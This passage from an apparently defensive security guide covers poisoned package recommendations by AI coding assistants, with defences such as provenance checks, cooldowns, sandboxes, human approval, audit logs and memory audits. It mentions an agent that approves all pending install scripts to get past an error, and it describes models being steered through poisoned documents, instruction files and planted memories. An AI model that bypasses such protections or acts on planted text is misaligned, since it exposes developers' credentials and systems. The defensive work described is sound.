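Other attackers have obtained valid provenance by taking over the real publishing process. In May 2026, someone published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, a TanStack workflow ran code from an outsider's pull request, and that code altered stored files that the release workflow reused. The attacker's code then ran inside the release workflow and took its publishing token. AppSec Santa (2026) points out that provenance proves which workflow produced a package, but not that the workflow ran legitimate code.

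In June, attackers used a maintainer's account to publish more than 30 malicious Red Hat packages. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* found that the packages passed every trust check between the repository and the registry. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

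An attacker who only wants an assistant to recommend a new package doesn't need any of these methods, because a package from their own repository gets a genuine attestation.

### Install scripts and sandboxes

The table compares the current defaults of npm and pnpm.

| Setting | npm 12 | pnpm 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | Off | One day, not strict |
| Dependencies' install scripts | Blocked unless the project allows them | Blocked unless the project allows them |
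| Packages from Git or web addresses | Blocked unless allowed | Blocked for dependencies of dependencies |

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* cites a finding that only 2.2% of npm packages have install scripts, so blocking the scripts affects relatively few legitimate packages, though it can break projects that compile code during installation. Developers can let trusted packages run their scripts by adding them to a list in the project's manifest. npm also has a command that approves every pending script at once. An agent that runs this command to get past an error removes the protection, so changes to the list need the same review as a new dependency.

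These defaults don't apply to older versions of npm or to Python's pip, and they don't stop malicious code that runs when the program first uses the package.

A sandbox limits the damage if an agent installs a malicious package. The agent installs and tests the package in an isolated environment that has no real passwords or keys and can connect only to approved addresses, so malware that runs there has little to steal. The protection ends when the team moves the program to its real servers, and some malware stays inactive until then. A sandbox also doesn't protect against a vulnerable version or a weak encryption setting, which may pass every test.

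### Human approval

A team can require a person to approve every new dependency. The workload depends on what counts as new. In Twist and Zhang's data, the rule would have applied to only the 1.3% of agents' pull requests that added a dependency. Bloom's much higher figures include every package an agent installs on a machine, even tools that never become part of a project.

As with a replacement notice, the reviewer has to check a source that the attacker didn't write, such as the page for the library the project already uses. The reviewer can also ask whether the project needs a new package at all.

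Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers catch a poisoned package recommendation. Approval at the merge also comes too late if the agent has already installed the package on the developer's machine, so approval has to be required before installation as well.

### Which control stops which result

| Control | Malicious package | Vulnerable version | Insecure alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
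| Existence check | No, once someone has registered it | No | No |
| Approved list with a private registry | Yes, unless someone approved it by mistake | Only if the list specifies safe versions | Only if it is an unapproved package |
| Cooldown | If it is new and someone finds it in time | No, if the release is old | No |
| Vulnerability database | Only after someone lists it | Yes, if the flaw is public | No |
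| Malware scan | Often, but known malware has got through | No | No |
| Lockfile with checksums | Stops later changes, not the first acceptance | No, and it keeps the version in place | No |
| Provenance | Stops some hijacked releases, not an attacker's own package | No | No |
| Blocked install scripts | Only if the harm is in the script | No | No |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage during installation and tests | Limits the damage during tests | No |
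| Human approval | If the reviewer checks an independent source | If the reviewer checks the version | If the reviewer reads the code |

A cooldown can stop a malicious package published this morning, and a vulnerability check can stop a release from 2023 with a known flaw, so the two complement each other. Like most of the other controls, they don't catch insecure code patterns such as home-made encryption. Catching these takes a code scanner with a suitable rule or a reviewer who reads the code.

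### Why layers can overlap

Using several controls helps less than it seems if they miss the same attacks. Suppose that attackers get 1,000 poisoned suggestions to a company's developers. Malware scanning would stop 80% of them and human review would stop 50%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any two controls:

$$\text{through}=1000\times\Pr[\text{passes scan}]\times\Pr[\text{passes review}\mid\text{passes scan}]$$

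The scan lets 200 of the 1,000 suggestions through. If the two controls fail independently, review stops half of those 200, and 100 get through. If every suggestion that passes the scan also passes review, all 200 get through. Review still stops 500 suggestions when the team tests it alone, but the scan would have stopped all 500 anyway.

The second case is plausible when the scanner and the reviewer rely on the same evidence. The PromptMink bait packages had clean code and good documentation, so they would pass both checks. An attacker can also test a package against public scanners before publishing it, so the packages that reach a reviewer may be the most convincing.

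A team learns more from testing its controls together than from adding up their separate results. Combining controls that rely on different evidence also helps. A cooldown uses the age of a release, an approved list uses earlier decisions, and a malware scan uses the code. Even a perfect README does not help an attacker get past the first two.

### Finding out that someone has steered a model

Some poisoned recommendations will get through, so the team needs a record of the model's inputs. For each suggested dependency, the tool can log the model's version, the retrieved documents, the instruction files and memories it loaded, and any search results. It can also store a hash of each text so the team can check later whether the text has changed. If a package turns out to be malicious, the team can look up which page recommended it and which other projects used the tool when it retrieved the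 same page.

The log shows what the model read, but not which text changed its answer. To test whether a suspicious page was responsible, the team can repeat the request many times with the page and many times without it, then compare how often the package appears. If the rate stays the same, the cause may be another text or the model's training.

A team can also look for problems before anyone reports one by regularly sending the assistant a fixed set of requests and checking the packages in its answers. If the assistant recommends the attacker's target in 5% of answers, 59 independent requests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since $1-0.95^{59}\approx 0.951$. If the rate is 1%, the team needs 299 requests for the same chance.

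The requests should cover different tasks. A 5% rate could mean that the model always names the target for one task in twenty and never for the others, in which case repeating a request for one of the others 59 times would not reveal the problem. The tests also have to use the same instruction files, memories and document search that developers use, or they will miss attacks that depend on any of these.

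Someone must also recognise the target when it appears. The team can spot an unknown package by comparing the answers with its approved list. Models often recommend vulnerable versions even without poisoning, so the team has to check whether the target version appears more often than in earlier runs.

Tests will not reveal an attack that needs a trigger unless at least one of the requests contains that trigger. Real requests and files from the team's own projects would include triggers such as the name of a framework the team uses, but not a phrase that only the attacker knows.

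### Checking what an assistant remembers

Planted memories require a separate audit. In June 2026, Microsoft said that its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, records memory updates in the organisation's audit log, where security staff can search them and set up alerts. Microsoft aims to trace each memory from the content Copilot read, through what it stored, to the memory's effect on later conversations.

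Filters also look for planted instructions before Copilot stores anything, and another check compares the memory with what the user was trying to do. Microsoft recommends recording the origin of every memory and letting users review, edit and delete stored memories. Microsoft gives no figures for how many planted memories these measures catch, and a notice that only says one package has replaced another might pass the filters.

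In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a user opens a document with hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant stores the attacker's text as a memory. The memory's origin matters because an investigator who checked only that conversation would not find the document. Anyone auditing a coding assistant should look for memories that name packages, preferred sources or security vendors, and ask whether the user meant to save them.

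### Recovering after an installation

The team should first stop the source from spreading the recommendation. For an instruction file, it can restore the last reviewed version and find in the project's history when the bad line was added. It then has to check every dependency added since that date. It should do the same for copies of the file in other projects and for any memories or rules that an agent wrote while the file was in place.

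If the team installed a vulnerable version, it upgrades and looks for signs that someone exploited the flaw. If it installed an insecure alternative, it has to find and rewrite the affected code, and perhaps replace data that the code failed to protect.

Deleting a malicious package isn't enough once it has run. The team has to assume that the attacker has every password, key and token the infected machine could reach. It should disconnect the machine, cancel those credentials and create new ones from a clean computer, because any created on the infected machine could go straight to the attacker. In the TanStack attack, an outside researcher noticed the malicious releases within twenty minutes, but AppSec Santa reports that installations during that time had already received the credential-stealing code. The worm also looked for other packages the victim could publish, so that it could spread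 through them.

If any of the stolen credentials could publish packages, the team also needs to check its own recent releases. Some stolen npm tokens should become less useful from about January 2027, when, according to GitHub, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish a package directly. A thief could still use one to upload a release, but a person would have to approve it before anyone else could install it.
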